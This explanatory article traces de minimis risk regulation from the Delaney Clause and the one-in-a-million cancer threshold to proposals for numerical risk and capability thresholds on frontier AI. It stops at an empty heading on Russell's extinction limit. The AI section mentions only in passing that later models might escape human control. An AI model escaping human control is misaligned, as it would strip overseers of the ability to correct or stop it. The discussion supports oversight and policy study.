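# De minimis risk, the Delaney Clause and thresholds for tiny AI risks

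## What did the Delaney Clause ban, and is the ban still in force?

A de minimis risk is one too small to be worth regulating or considering in a decision. The term comes from the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, which means "the law does not concern itself with trifles." Since 1958, American legislators, regulators and judges have argued over whether any cancer risk from food is small enough to ignore, and over who may decide. People who work on advanced AI now face similar questions about much larger harms: whether a regulator can set a numerical limit on the risk from an AI system, and whether anyone may ignore a very small probability of human extinction.

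The food dispute centres on the Delaney Clause, a provision of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act named after its sponsor, New York congressman James Delaney. It bars any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. The clause is still in force, though Congress exempted pesticide residues from it in 1996, and some later writers have mistaken that change for a repeal.

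Regulators measure the danger from a carcinogen, a substance that causes cancer, as a lifetime excess cancer risk, which is the added chance of getting cancer from a lifetime's exposure. If that risk is one in a million, they would expect one extra cancer among a million people exposed for life. They estimate the risk through quantitative risk assessment, which Judge Williams (1987) described in four steps in *Public Citizen v. Young*, a ruling on two cosmetic dyes. Assessors establish that the substance causes the harm, work out how the harm varies with dose, estimate how much of the substance people take in, and combine the results to describe how large the risk is. The evidence always has gaps, which assessors fill with assumptions, and Williams noted that choosing among these assumptions is partly a matter of policy.

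### The words of the clause

Judge Schroeder (1992) recounted in *Les v. Reilly* that the clause arose after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed small residues of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. Delaney told a House subcommittee that this decision had opened a door which "should be slammed shut and locked". His own bill did not pass, but Congress put its anticancer language into the Food Additives Amendment of 1958. Under that law, nobody may add a substance to food until a regulation sets out how to use it safely. An additive can never "be deemed to be safe if it is found to induce cancer" in people or animals that eat it, or in tests suited to judging food additives. This rule applies regardless of the dose, the likelihood of cancer or the additive's usefulness.

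Congress wrote a nearly identical clause into the Color Additive Amendments of 1960. It says a dye that induces cancer "shall be deemed unsafe, and shall not be listed", which means the FDA cannot permit its use. A third clause, which covers drugs for animals, grew out of the food additive rule and became a separate provision of the Act in 1968.

The food clause applies only to food additives, and the legal definition of a food additive excludes substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS). It also doesn't cover carcinogens that occur naturally in food. Congress knew about these by 1960, when a drug company executive gave it a list of items that had come under suspicion in animal tests, including coffee, tea, milk and eggs.

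### Why Congress left no discretion

Arthur Flemming, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, who oversaw the FDA, made the main argument for the ban at the 1960 hearings. He testified that animal tests can show that a substance causes cancer, but that "no one can tell us with any assurance at all" how to find a safe dose. An official with discretion to allow a small amount would therefore have no basis for the decision. Under the ban, scientists use their full judgment to decide whether a substance causes cancer, but they have no further discretion once they find that it does.

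Flemming's second argument does not depend on ignorance about doses. He argued that people already take in some carcinogens they cannot avoid, so the government has more reason to stop anyone from adding others on purpose. He also said that if scientists ever found a sound basis for setting safe amounts, his department would ask Congress for authority to set them, and elected representatives would examine the evidence first.

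Several witnesses wanted a looser rule, and some proposed letting the Secretary allow a minute amount of a carcinogen once a group of scientists had concluded that it was "probably without hazard". The House committee rejected this because it thought the change would weaken the clause.

Flemming's main argument is about thresholds, meaning doses below which a carcinogen does nothing, and it is narrower than the rule it supported. Someone can doubt that thresholds exist and still estimate that a given dose will cause one cancer in ten million lifetimes. Once assessors could make such estimates, people could challenge the claim that officials had no basis for discretion. The biology also changed, and by 1987 Williams could cite a textbook account in which substances that start a cancer have no threshold but substances that only promote its growth do.

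### Cattle hormones and saccharin

Congress made the first exception in 1962. Farmers were feeding cattle diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone that speeds growth but is also a carcinogen. Congress exempted such substances in animal feed from the clause if they did not harm the animal and a government-approved test found "no residue" in meat, milk or eggs. The animal drug clause still contains this exception.

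A chemist cannot show that meat contains none of a substance, only that it contains less than the test can detect. Because the exception referred to a test, whether a drug was legal depended on how sensitive a test the FDA demanded. The agency arrived at one in a million when it tried to set that sensitivity.

Congress made an exception for saccharin. In 1977 the FDA moved to ban it after a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats fed very large amounts. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and dieters and diabetics protested. Within the year Congress passed the Saccharin Study and Labeling Act, which blocked the ban for eighteen months and required a warning label instead. Congress kept extending the delay, and in 2000, after government toxicologists had removed saccharin from their list of suspected carcinogens, it dropped the label requirement too.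 None of this changed the clause itself. This was roughly the procedure Flemming had described, in which Congress would decide hard cases. But it worked for a product with millions of loyal users, which an obscure dye does not have.

### Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19

In August 1986 the FDA approved two dyes for use in cosmetics. It agreed that both caused cancer in laboratory animals, and had rejected industry's complaints about the tests. It justified the approval by how small the risk was. A panel of Public Health Service scientists had put the lifetime excess cancer risk, at worst, at one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and one in nine million for Red No. 19. The FDA conceded that a literal reading of the clause would forbid both dyes, but claimed an "inherent authority" to disregard trivial risks. It indicated that any lifetime risk below one in a million would qualify. Public Citizen,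 a consumer group, sued the agency.

The judges of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted the estimates for the sake of the case and agreed that the risks were trivial. Williams borrowed comparisons from the cosmetics industry. Eating one peanut with the permitted level of aflatoxin, a poison made by mould, every 250 days carries a lifetime risk of one in a million. So does spending about 17 hours a year in Denver, where cosmic radiation is stronger, instead of in Washington. The red dye's risk was a ninth of that. A person would need exposure to more than 2,000 chemicals, each with a one-in-a-million risk, to reach a hundredth of an average male smoker's risk.

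American judges often read a de minimis exception into a statute that does not mention one. In *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), the same court had come close to presuming such an exception unless Congress had been "extraordinarily rigid". The court therefore had to decide whether Congress had been that rigid about dyes, and Williams concluded that it had. The provision next to the clause requires the FDA to weigh exposure, cumulative effects and other factors when it judges any other danger from a dye. The clause itself says only that the FDA may not approve a dye found to cause cancer. The House committee had also rejected a proposal much like the FDA's.

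The government argued that Flemming's doubts about safe thresholds did not settle the matter, because a trivial risk is different from a safe threshold. Williams agreed that the two differ but thought the difference weakened the government's case. He reasoned that if Congress would not allow a dose on the assumption that it was harmless, it could hardly have meant to allow one known to do a little harm.

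After the lawsuit began, the FDA also argued that "induce cancer" was a term of art, and that a dye posing a trivial risk to people did not legally induce cancer, even if it caused cancer in rats. Williams saw this as the same question in different words. Laboratories give animals high doses because they have to use short tests on a few animals to learn about the risk to millions of people exposed for decades. Congress knew this when it made animal tests sufficient grounds for a ban.

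Williams ruled against the FDA "with some reluctance", and much of the opinion explains why. The clause is absolute about cancer, while the rest of the Act tolerates some risk of other harms. If a manufacturer has to replace a carcinogenic dye that has a lifetime risk of one in 20 million with a toxic but non-carcinogenic one whose risk is one in 10 million, the public is worse off under a law meant to protect its safety. As far as Williams could determine, nobody had pointed this out to the legislators. He still found their choice understandable, because they were alarmed about cancer, thought dyes had little value beyond what Delaney called "eye appeal", and expected to hear from the agency if the rule caused problems.

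### Pesticides on raw and processed food

Williams did not rule on the food additive clause. The Ninth Circuit considered it in 1992 in a case about pesticides, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates.

Carcinogenic pesticides fell under different rules on raw crops and in processed food. The EPA could allow one on a raw crop up to a set limit, after weighing its benefits. The residue stayed legal in processed food if its concentration did not exceed the raw-crop limit. Above that limit, it counted as a food additive and the Delaney Clause applied. In a hypothetical case where the limit on grapes was 10 parts per million, a weak carcinogen that reached 12 parts per million as the grapes dried into raisins would be illegal, while a much stronger one that stayed at 10 in grape juice would be legal. The ban depended on whether processing concentrated the residue above the limit,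 which may have little to do with how dangerous the residue was. A 1987 National Academy of Sciences report described this problem and named it the Delaney paradox.

The EPA responded in 1988 much as the FDA had done with its dyes. It found that four pesticides caused cancer, judged the risk de minimis, and continued to permit benomyl on raisins and tomato products, mancozeb on raisins and in bran and flour, phosmet in cottonseed oil, and trifluralin in mint oils. California, the Natural Resources Defense Council, Public Citizen, a federation of trade unions and several individuals petitioned against the decision (EPA, 1996). Schroeder ruled for the petitioners. She found the words of the clause "clear and mandatory" and rejected the argument that Congress had never meant to cover pesticides, because Aramite, which was part of the clause's history, was a pesticide. She did not defend the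 paradox, but wrote that the EPA was asking for a more enlightened system than the one Congress had enacted, and that "if there is to be a change, it is for Congress to direct."

The ruling affected raw crops as well as processed foods such as raisins. GAO, Congress's audit office, pointed to an EPA policy under which a pesticide that could not get a limit for processed food also had to lose its limit on the raw crop. Farmers therefore stood to lose the use of some pesticides on entire crops, even though the EPA thought those pesticides nearly harmless.

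The Food Quality Protection Act, which became law in August 1996, removed pesticide residues from the legal definition of a food additive, so the clause no longer applies to them. Residues in both raw and processed food must instead meet a single standard of reasonable certainty that no harm will result from aggregate exposure through all foods and other sources, such as drinking water. The Act also adds an extra margin of safety, normally tenfold, for infants and children.

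The figure of one in a million appears in the House committee's report, not in that standard. The committee noted that the EPA treated a lifetime cancer risk of that size as negligible, and expected the agency to continue doing so. Before the Act, GAO had also reported that the EPA generally treated an added lifetime risk of one in a million or lower as negligible, using conservative assumptions. Where losing a pesticide would bring greater dangers or disrupt the food supply, the Act lets the EPA accept up to ten times the usual yearly risk and twice the usual lifetime risk, but it never states what the usual risk is.

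### The clause since 2018

The clause's rules for additives and dyes did not change in 1996, and the FDA has applied them several times in recent years. In October 2018 it withdrew its approval of six synthetic flavourings, including myrcene and pulegone, because they had caused cancer in animals. The FDA said at the time that they were unlikely to harm anyone at the levels in use. Food makers may still use the same chemicals if they are extracted from plants.

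The order on Red No. 3, a food and drug dye, shows how strict the rule is. The FDA explained in the Federal Register (2025) that high doses of the dye cause thyroid tumours in male rats through a hormonal effect to which rodents are far more sensitive than people. Mice, gerbils, dogs and female rats did not get the tumours. The highest human exposure is 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, and the dose with no harmful effect in rats is 35.8 milligrams per kilogram. (The FDA called this a 210-fold margin, though its two figures give about 143.) The agency concluded that the dye met the ordinary standard of safety, a reasonable certainty of no harm, but that the FDA still had to withdraw the listing, "regardless of the probability, or risk, of cancer". The ban takes effect on 15 January 2027 for food and on 18 January 2028 for drugs that people swallow.

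The clause leaves the FDA no choice once it rules on a substance, but in practice the agency has had wide latitude over when to rule. In 1990 the FDA ended the use of Red No. 3 in cosmetics and in drugs applied to the skin because it had concluded that the dye caused cancer in rats. The dye's listing for food, granted in 1969, stayed in force for another 35 years, until consumer groups petitioned against it.

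Methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers, has a similar history. Williams recorded that the FDA approved it as a food additive in 1985 on the basis of a risk assessment, despite the clause. In the *Color Additive Petition* (2023), the Environmental Defense Fund and its allies asked the agency to withdraw approval of this and two other solvents for making, marking or colouring food. On 9 November 2026 the FDA (2026) granted part of the petition under the clause, and from 11 January 2027 nobody may use methylene chloride in inks that mark fruit and vegetables. On the same day it ended the use of all three solvents in making annatto, paprika and turmeric colours, but it did so because the colour manufacturers had shown that the industry no longer used them, not because of the clause. Press coverage tended to treat the two actions as one. Zimmerman (2026), in *FDA revokes authorization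 of some chemicals used in food dye production*, reported that consumer groups still see technicalities that can let carcinogens into food.

The larger question is whether the solvent should be used in making food itself, as when some coffee companies use it to remove caffeine. EDF's *Food Additive Petition* (2023) asks the FDA to end those uses too, along with those of benzene and two other solvents.

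In August 2026 the FDA (2026) proposed a rule that bears only indirectly on the clause. Companies would have to notify the agency when they treat a substance as generally recognised as safe, a decision they can now make privately. The law professor Farber (2026), in *FDA’s Worrisome Proposal on Toxins in Food Additives*, found some of the proposal reasonable but warned that one provision could expand the use of toxic additives. He presumably meant a wider exemption for very low exposures. The exemption now covers only materials in contact with food, but would extend to any substance used in food, according to *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notification* (2026), a summary by the testing company Eurofins. The limit would also change from 0.5 parts per billion of the diet to 0.025 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day. For a 60-kilogram adult who eats and drinks three kilograms a day, both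 limits equal 1.5 micrograms. The existing exemption excludes substances known to cause cancer in people or animals. If the final rule keeps that exclusion, the change should not affect the clause, and a regulation cannot amend a statute in any case. Comments on the proposal close on 9 December 2026.

### Is the strict rule a good one?

Supporters of the rule can argue that the alternative relies on weak evidence. A risk of one in 19 billion comes from a model, and nobody could check it by counting cancers. One of the two assessments before the FDA in 1986 came from the cosmetics industry's trade association, which wanted both dyes approved. Under the strict rule, regulators and companies argue only about whether a substance causes cancer, which an experiment can settle, and not about how large the risk is, which depends on assumptions. CSPI's *EPA banned methylene chloride*, an appeal from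 the consumer group that led the Red No. 3 petition, relies on this simpler test when it argues that an additive is no longer safe once studies show it causes cancer.

Small risks also add up. The cosmetics industry told the court that scientists had found more than 500 animal carcinogens by 1978. A person exposed for life to 500 of them, each carrying a one-in-a-million risk, would face a combined risk of about one in 2,000. That is far below the risk from smoking, but it is not obviously trivial. Adding up risks does little to justify banning Orange No. 17, however, because 500 dyes like it would together carry a risk of about one in 38 million.

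Richard Merrill, a former chief counsel of the FDA whom Schroeder quotes, called the clause "an explicit and imprudent expression of legislative will", and the record since 1986 mostly supports his view. The FDA has had to ban a dye that it considers safe for people, and it has banned synthetic copies of chemicals that remain legal when they come from a plant. Williams's worry about substitutes seems the most serious objection, because it counts against the rule even for someone who cares only about safety. It is also the hardest to assess, because his two dyes were hypothetical and the clause gives the FDA no reason to study whether the replacements for Red No. 3 will be better or worse.

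The rule has probably remained tolerable because people usually give up little by obeying it. Shoppers, for example, can do without a particular red dye. Congress made exceptions when obeying the rule would have been a heavy burden, for cattle farmers in 1962, saccharin users in 1977 and growers in 1996.

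## Where did the one-in-a-million threshold come from, and what does it measure?

The one-in-a-million threshold came out of a dispute over how sensitive a test for drug residues in meat had to be. In 1973 the FDA proposed a threshold of one in 100 million, a figure it took from a 1961 statistics paper, and in 1977 it relaxed this to one in a million. It did not derive the one-in-a-million figure from data about cancer.

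### Virtual safety

Nathan Mantel and W. Ray Bryan, who wrote the paper, worked at the National Cancer Institute. Kelly (1991), in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, traced their work to Flemming's department. Shortly before Thanksgiving 1959, Flemming advised Americans not to buy cranberries because some carried traces of a carcinogenic weedkiller. His department then asked the institute for help in finding safe levels of such substances. At about the same time, Flemming was telling Congress that nobody knew how to find a safe level.

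*"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* (Mantel and Bryan, 1961) starts from the fact that no experiment can prove a substance harmless. If 100 mice receive a dose and none develops a tumour, the true risk could still be as high as 4.5%, because at that risk a group of 100 would escape tumours one time in a hundred. To show directly that the risk is below one in 100 million, a laboratory would need about 460 million tumour-free mice. Mantel and Bryan thought a demand for absolute safety could be dangerous, because officials who cannot get proof may settle for a tumour-free result in 100 animals.

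They proposed instead to choose a risk so low that it amounts to "virtual safety", and then to estimate the dose that would produce that risk. They chose one in 100 million, but called the figure arbitrary and said others might suit other circumstances.

To get from the tested dose to the safe one, they expressed each risk as a position on a bell curve. A risk of 4.5% lies 1.695 standard deviations below the middle of the curve and a risk of one in 100 million lies 5.612 below it, a difference of 3.917. They assumed that each tenfold cut in dose moves the risk down the curve by at least one standard deviation on average. The dose must therefore fall by a factor of 10^3.917, or about 8,300. If 100 mice stay free of tumours, the safe dose is 1/8,300 of the dose the mice received.

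The assumed slope was deliberately shallow. Ordinary poisons usually show a slope at least ten times as steep, and a shallower slope requires a larger cut in dose. The method also gave companies a reason to run bigger experiments. With 1,000 tumour-free mice, the safe dose rises to 1/1,000 of the tested dose, and with ten it falls to 1/190,000.

Nobody can check the slope at doses too low to produce visible tumours, and Mantel and Bryan identified a case where their assumption would fail. If a single particle is enough to cause the harm, risk falls only in proportion to dose. Reducing the risk from 1% to one in 100 million then requires a millionfold cut in dose, while their method requires a cut of only about 2,000-fold. They warned against using the method where this might be true. In the 1970s, scientists came to think that one mutated cell could start a cancer, which made the proportional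 relationship plausible for many carcinogens (Crump, 2018, *Cancer Risk Assessment and the Biostatistical Revolution of the 1970s*).

### From one in 100 million to one in a million

The FDA needed such a method because of the exception for cattle drugs that leave "no residue" in meat. *An improved Mantel-Bryan procedure for 'safety' testing of carcinogens* (Mantel, Bohidar and colleagues, 1975) explained that forbidding any detectable residue may endanger the public while tests are crude, and becomes far too strict once they are extremely sensitive. If regulators set a maximum risk instead, a laboratory only has to detect amounts above the corresponding dose.

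In a Federal Register notice of July 1973, the FDA proposed to do this using the Mantel-Bryan method and a lifetime risk of one in 100 million. It described the result as "an arbitrary but conservative level". The final rule of February 1977 changed the figure to one in a million, a risk the agency considered "of insignificant public health concern". It compared this with the average American's chance of dying in a motor accident, about one in 4,000 per year. Rodricks, who was an FDA scientist at the time, recalled in *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* (2019) that the agency's chief lawyer, Peter Barton Hutt, had suggested the new figure.

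The FDA proposed the rule again in March 1979 and defended the change in its notice. Many commenters had called one in 100 million unnecessarily conservative, and the agency now agreed that it was "unduly limiting" without much benefit to health. It said an acceptable risk should not significantly increase human cancer and, within that limit, should "be as high as possible" so that people could keep using carcinogenic animal drugs and food additives.

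These criteria explain why the figure should be above zero, but not why it should be one in a million, because they do not define a significant increase. The FDA wrote that it was difficult to choose between one in a million and one in 10,000, and that it had taken the more conservative number. Outsiders had suggested figures from one in 20,000 to one in 100 million.

The hundredfold change also mattered less than it seems to. Under the Mantel-Bryan method, it raises the permitted dose only about sevenfold. In the example of the 100 mice, the safe dose goes from 1/8,300 of the tested dose to about 1/1,100. The FDA later switched to a method in which risk is proportional to dose, as the National Academies' *Review of Acceptable Cancer Risk Levels* records. On that method a risk of one in a million corresponds to about 1/45,000 of the tested dose, which is stricter than the 1973 proposal. (Rodricks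 remembered the new figure and the new method as a single proposal, but the 1977 rule still applied the figure to the Mantel-Bryan calculation.)

The FDA issued the final rule on 31 December 1987, and it was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026, under the title *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987). The rule's one-in-a-million figure is a maximum lifetime risk of cancer in the test animals. The FDA assumes that the concentration corresponding to that risk would not significantly increase the risk to people if it were present in their whole diet. According to the Federal Register, this definition means that a residue can legally count as "no residue" even when a laboratory can detect it in meat.

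The risk estimates that regulators compare with the one-in-a-million threshold are usually upper limits. When the FDA estimated that saccharin caused 1,200 cancer deaths a year, for example, it meant that the true figure was between zero and 1,200.

### Does the number need a scientific basis?

By 1991 American agencies were applying the one-in-a-million threshold to pesticides, polluted groundwater and hazardous waste sites. Kelly telephoned officials, environmental groups and two former heads of the EPA to ask where it had come from, but nobody at any agency that used it knew. Mantel told her "We just pulled it out of a hat" when she asked about his original figure.

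Kelly concluded that the one-in-a-million threshold had no sound scientific, social or economic basis as a target for cleaning up waste sites, though the country had spent billions of dollars pursuing it. She also complained that the public had hardly debated it, and counted only two comments on the FDA's rules. Her count seems to conflict with the "many comments" the FDA mentioned in 1979, unless she was counting a different round of comments.

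A threshold can be defended as a policy choice that doesn't need to be derived from data. A legislature can set the voting age at 18 even though no experiment shows that it should be 18 rather than 17. Mantel and Bryan likewise wrote that nobody can determine a safe dose without first defining a permissible risk. Attempts to derive the number from data tend to hide this choice. Paul Milvy of the EPA described two proposals that based a negligible dose of radiation on random variation, one in natural radiation and the other in cancer deaths, and arrived at doses that differed by a factor of 250. In *De Minimis Risk and the Integration of Actual and Perceived Risks from Chemical Carcinogens* (1987), he suspected that analysts try methods until one gives a result that fits their values.

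This reply defeats the charge that the number is unscientific, but Kelly made a stronger objection. The FDA had meant one in a million as a level of risk that was "essentially zero", below which it would not look further. Other agencies then treated it as the highest acceptable risk. She compared this to a police force that cannot detect speeds below one mile an hour, and so makes one mile an hour the speed limit. She agreed that acceptability is a matter of judgment, but thought that the people exposed or their health officials should make that judgment. For waste sites, agencies had mostly just carried the number over from meat regulation. For air pollution, however, Congress itself put one in a million into the Clean Air Act in 1990, as a level below which a source needs no further standard.

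### Comar's two limits

Kelly's complaint depends on a distinction that Cyril Comar, a Cornell professor who also worked for the electricity industry's research institute, had drawn in a one-page editorial in *Science*. Comar (1979), in *Risk: A Pragmatic De Minimis Approach*, offered four guidelines:

1. Get rid of a risk, whatever its size, if it brings no benefit or people can easily avoid it.
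2. Get rid of risks of about one in 10,000 per year or more, unless their benefits clearly outweigh them.
3. For now, ignore all other risks of about one in 100,000 per year or less.
4. Study the risks between these figures, and weigh the risk of acting against the risk of not acting.

He justified the lower figure by comparing it with the risks people already face. An American child aged one to four had a one in 1,425 chance of dying in 1975, and an extra risk of one in 100,000 would have raised that by only 1.4%.

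Comar's figure was a risk of one in 100,000 per year, which adds up to about 700 in a million over 70 years. That is much higher than the FDA's threshold of one in a million over a lifetime, which some later writers mistakenly credit to him.

| | Risk per year | Risk over 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| Comar's upper figure | 1 in 10,000 | about 7,000 in a million |
| Comar's lower figure | 1 in 100,000 | about 700 in a million |
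| The FDA's figure | about 1 in 70 million | 1 in a million |

Comar was therefore willing to ignore risks about 700 times as large as the FDA's limit. The gap is somewhat wider than that, because he counted deaths and the FDA counted cancers, which are not always fatal. An American radiation protection body proposed the same yearly figure of one in 100,000 as a limit on the public's average risk. The National Academies suggest treating a yearly risk of that size as one of obvious concern.

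Comar's lower figure is a de minimis level, below which regulators disregard a risk. His upper figure is roughly a tolerability limit, above which a risk is unacceptable, although he allowed exceptions for very large benefits. Regulators weigh the risks in between. New Jersey's rules for waste incinerators, which Kelly quoted with approval, had the same structure. The state treated added lifetime risks below one in a million as negligible and those above one in 10,000 as unacceptable, and judged the rest case by case. In these terms, Kelly accused agencies of using a de minimis level as a tolerability limit.

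Comar's first guideline fits the scheme less neatly because it tells regulators to eliminate even a tiny risk if it has no benefit or is easy to avoid. The consultant Fiksel (1987), in *De Minimis Risk: From Concept to Practice*, argued that a de minimis level should not depend on benefits at all. If officials must check whether each small risk has a benefit, they lose much of the time the level was supposed to save. But Comar's version seems closer to most people's belief that nobody should impose even a small risk on others for no reason.

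### The case for ignoring small risks, and the objections

In May 1985 regulators, scientists and lawyers met in Washington to discuss whether agencies should adopt de minimis levels openly. Whipple (1987) published the proceedings in *De Minimis Risk* and argued in favour. Every agency already ignores some risks because its budget is too limited to address them all. By then chemists could detect some substances at parts per trillion, so agencies had many more small risks to consider. Where science cannot find a harmless dose, officials can use a de minimis level to decide where to stop regulating. Whipple also thought such levels were politically attractive because officials could drop trivial cases without openly trading lives against money.

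The participants generally agreed that a universal threshold was impractical. People care about whether they chose a risk, how familiar it is and what they gain from it, as well as its size. But the contributors also found some risk levels so low that agencies had apparently never regulated them in any setting.

Joshua Menkes and the sociologist Scott Frey were the most sceptical contributors. In *De Minimis Risk as a Regulatory Tool* (1987), they asked who has the authority to set a number for everyone, since figures such as Comar's seemed to rest on professional judgment alone. An agency could instead infer the level from risks that people already tolerate, but then it has to assume "that what is, ought to be". They also worried that because each agency looks only at the risks in its own field, agencies can approve many small risks while nobody tracks the total. The substances may also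 interact and do more harm together than separately.

Another participant, Richard Ayres, objected that a de minimis policy would give "an undeserved moral legitimacy" to people who create small risks. He feared that courts might then award victims less compensation and that later regulation would become harder. The EPA's radiation office tried to avoid a moral judgment by calling such risks "below regulatory concern", which implies only that the agency has better uses for its time. In 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a policy under that name that would have allowed lifetime cancer risks of about 3.5 in 10,000 at closed nuclear sites, but public objections defeated it, according to *A Survey of Residual Cancer Risks* (Sadowitz and Graham, 1995).

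In *Significant Risk Is Not the Antonym of De Minimis Risk* (1987), Daniel Byrd and Lester Lave focused more on the risks between the two limits, from a lifetime risk of about one in 1,000 down to one in 10 million. They found that agencies' decisions were least predictable in this range. They wanted each agency to rank its options by cost per life saved and start with the cheapest. They wanted no de minimis level, so an agency could still act on a tiny risk if removing it cost very little. But an agency cannot work out the costs for every hazard, and Byrd and Lave acknowledged the danger of "paralysis by analysis". They therefore suggested that agencies should not spend effort on groups of 100 people or fewer, which brings back a cutoff, though one based on group size instead of risk.

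### One person's risk and a whole country's

The one-in-a-million threshold measures individual risk, the added chance that one exposed person will get cancer over a lifetime. Population risk is the expected number of added cancers among everyone exposed. If all 340 million or so Americans consume a substance with a one-in-a-million risk, the expected number is 340 over a 70-year lifetime, or about five a year. If 1,000 people live near a factory and each has a risk of one in 10,000, the expected number is 0.1, so there will probably be none. Each of the factory's neighbours faces 100 times the individual risk of someone who consumes the substance, but the population risk is 3,400 times smaller.

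The same arithmetic shows why Menkes and Frey worried about accumulation. If everyone in the country were exposed for life to 500 carcinogens, each carrying a one-in-a-million risk, we would expect 170,000 cancers over 70 years, or about 2,400 a year. That is a small share of all cancers, since about one person in three gets cancer anyway, but no agency would ignore a single substance that caused so many.

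A de minimis level for individuals therefore permits more cancers as the exposed population grows. Sadowitz and Graham pointed out that the FDA had used one in a million to protect 200 million people who ate meat, while some EPA offices used the same number to protect one hypothetical person with the highest possible exposure.

Two chapters of Whipple's volume, Travis and Richter's *On Defining a De Minimis Risk Level for Carcinogens* (1987) and one by Milvy, compared past decisions with both kinds of risk. When the whole US population was exposed, agencies usually regulated lifetime risks above one in a million. For small groups, they usually acted only above about one in 10,000. Milvy proposed a formula that follows this pattern, in which the de minimis level for a population of P people is the square root of (1/1,000,000 × 236/P). It gives one in a million for 236 million people, about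 one in 6,500 for 10,000 people, and about one in 650 for 100.

Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987), in *Cancer risk management*, reviewed 132 federal decisions and disagreed with Milvy about the cause. They found that the size of the exposed population alone did not predict regulation well, but the expected number of cancers combined with individual risk did. In the middle zone, agencies generally acted if regulation cost less than $2 million per life saved. Most of the decisions in the main comparison date from the early 1980s, so they may reflect the views of one administration as much as any lasting public standard. The decisions also show only what agencies did, so Menkes and Frey's objection to treating existing practice as a guide applies too.

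For example, the EPA declined to regulate radioactive emissions from plants that make elemental phosphorus. The emissions gave the most exposed neighbours a lifetime cancer risk of about one in 1,000, a thousand times the FDA's limit for meat. The EPA said that it might well have regulated the plants if it had considered only those neighbours. It declined partly because few people were exposed, so it expected few cancers in total.

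## Can a numerical limit on risk be set for frontier AI?

A government could write a numerical limit on AI risk into law, as Congress did for air pollution, but finding out whether an AI system meets it would be harder. The proposals discussed here concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Such models might help criminals attack computer networks or help terrorists make biological weapons, and some researchers fear that later models could escape human control.

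### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of limit. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of a harm. For example, a company might promise not to release a model if doing so would raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the company must add safeguards, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

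Capability is only a proxy for risk, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, whether they can get access to it, and how well society defends itself. But capability is much easier to measure than risk, since testers can give a model a hacking task and see whether it succeeds, whereas nobody can observe the probability of a catastrophe.

Koessler and her co-authors therefore recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then build a risk model, which maps the steps from an AI system's abilities to the harm, and use it to estimate the capability threshold, the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. The FDA did something similar when it converted a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million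 into a concentration that a chemist could look for in meat.

The calculation would inform the choice of threshold but not settle it, because the estimates are still unreliable. Before a release, a company could also compare a direct estimate of the risk with its limit. If the estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

### Arguments for and against a number

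A company that sets capability thresholds without estimating risk may set them for the wrong capabilities, or be strict about biology and lax about hacking without realising it. If it measures both dangers in expected deaths or dollars, it can treat them consistently. Koessler and colleagues conceded that risk estimates would achieve this without a threshold. A threshold adds a commitment made in advance, so a company cannot see an estimate first and then decide that the risk is acceptable. It also leaves companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards, which matters when the technology changes quickly.

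The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risks well. There have been few incidents to learn from, so estimates rely on risk models and expert judgment. The information is also split between companies, which know what their AI models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weak points in society.

Critics also say that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its makers to foresee or be responsible for. The reply is that a regulator can specify which harms count, perhaps starting with single large disasters where no other company stands between the developer and the harm. People will also disagree about how to value a life or how much to care about future generations, but companies already make these judgments implicitly whenever they release a model.

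A fixed limit also gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates, and the uncertainty makes this easy to do. One proposed remedy is to divide a biological attack into five stages, from having the idea to releasing the agent, and have different assessors estimate the probability of each, so that no single assessor can steer the result. However, small biases multiply, so if each assessor halves the probability of one stage, the final estimate is 1/32 of what it should be. Having regulators make their own estimates seems better, though it would take a lot of expertise that they may not have.

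### Limits for aircraft and reactors

Other industries have used numerical limits for decades. Koessler and colleagues cite an American aviation rule that failures preventing a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, someone who flies for 1,000 hours over a lifetime faces a one-in-a-million risk, the same as the FDA's figure.

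British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's annual risk of death from a plant "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. The higher number is a tolerability limit, and the lower one works as a de minimis level. In many industries, companies must keep reducing risks in the middle range until the cost becomes "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Over 70 years, the lower British number adds up to about 70 in a million, which is 70 times the FDA's threshold of one in a million over a lifetime.

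Most regulators seem to have taken their numbers from other industries or countries, much as American agencies took one in a million from the FDA. They agree fairly well about how much risk to one person is acceptable, but not about disasters. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly probability they accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

Copying a risk limit from another industry may work badly for AI because its benefits may not resemble those of any other industry. Maritime regulators used aviation to work out how much benefit justifies the risk of one death. They measured aviation's benefit by company revenue, but an AI company's revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery.

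A regulator also has to decide what each limit covers. American rocket launches used to have separate risk limits for debris, toxic gas and blast, each 30 in a million. Their regulator replaced these with one combined limit of 100 in a million, which left the total about the same. If a regulator gave every AI company or every model its own limit, the total risk could grow with the number of companies or models, the way many small cancer risks can add up.

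For dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit only the risk that a model adds. It is unclear what to compare the model with. If the comparison includes competitors' models, each company can argue that its own model adds very little risk, even when the models together add a lot.

### Russell's limit for human extinction

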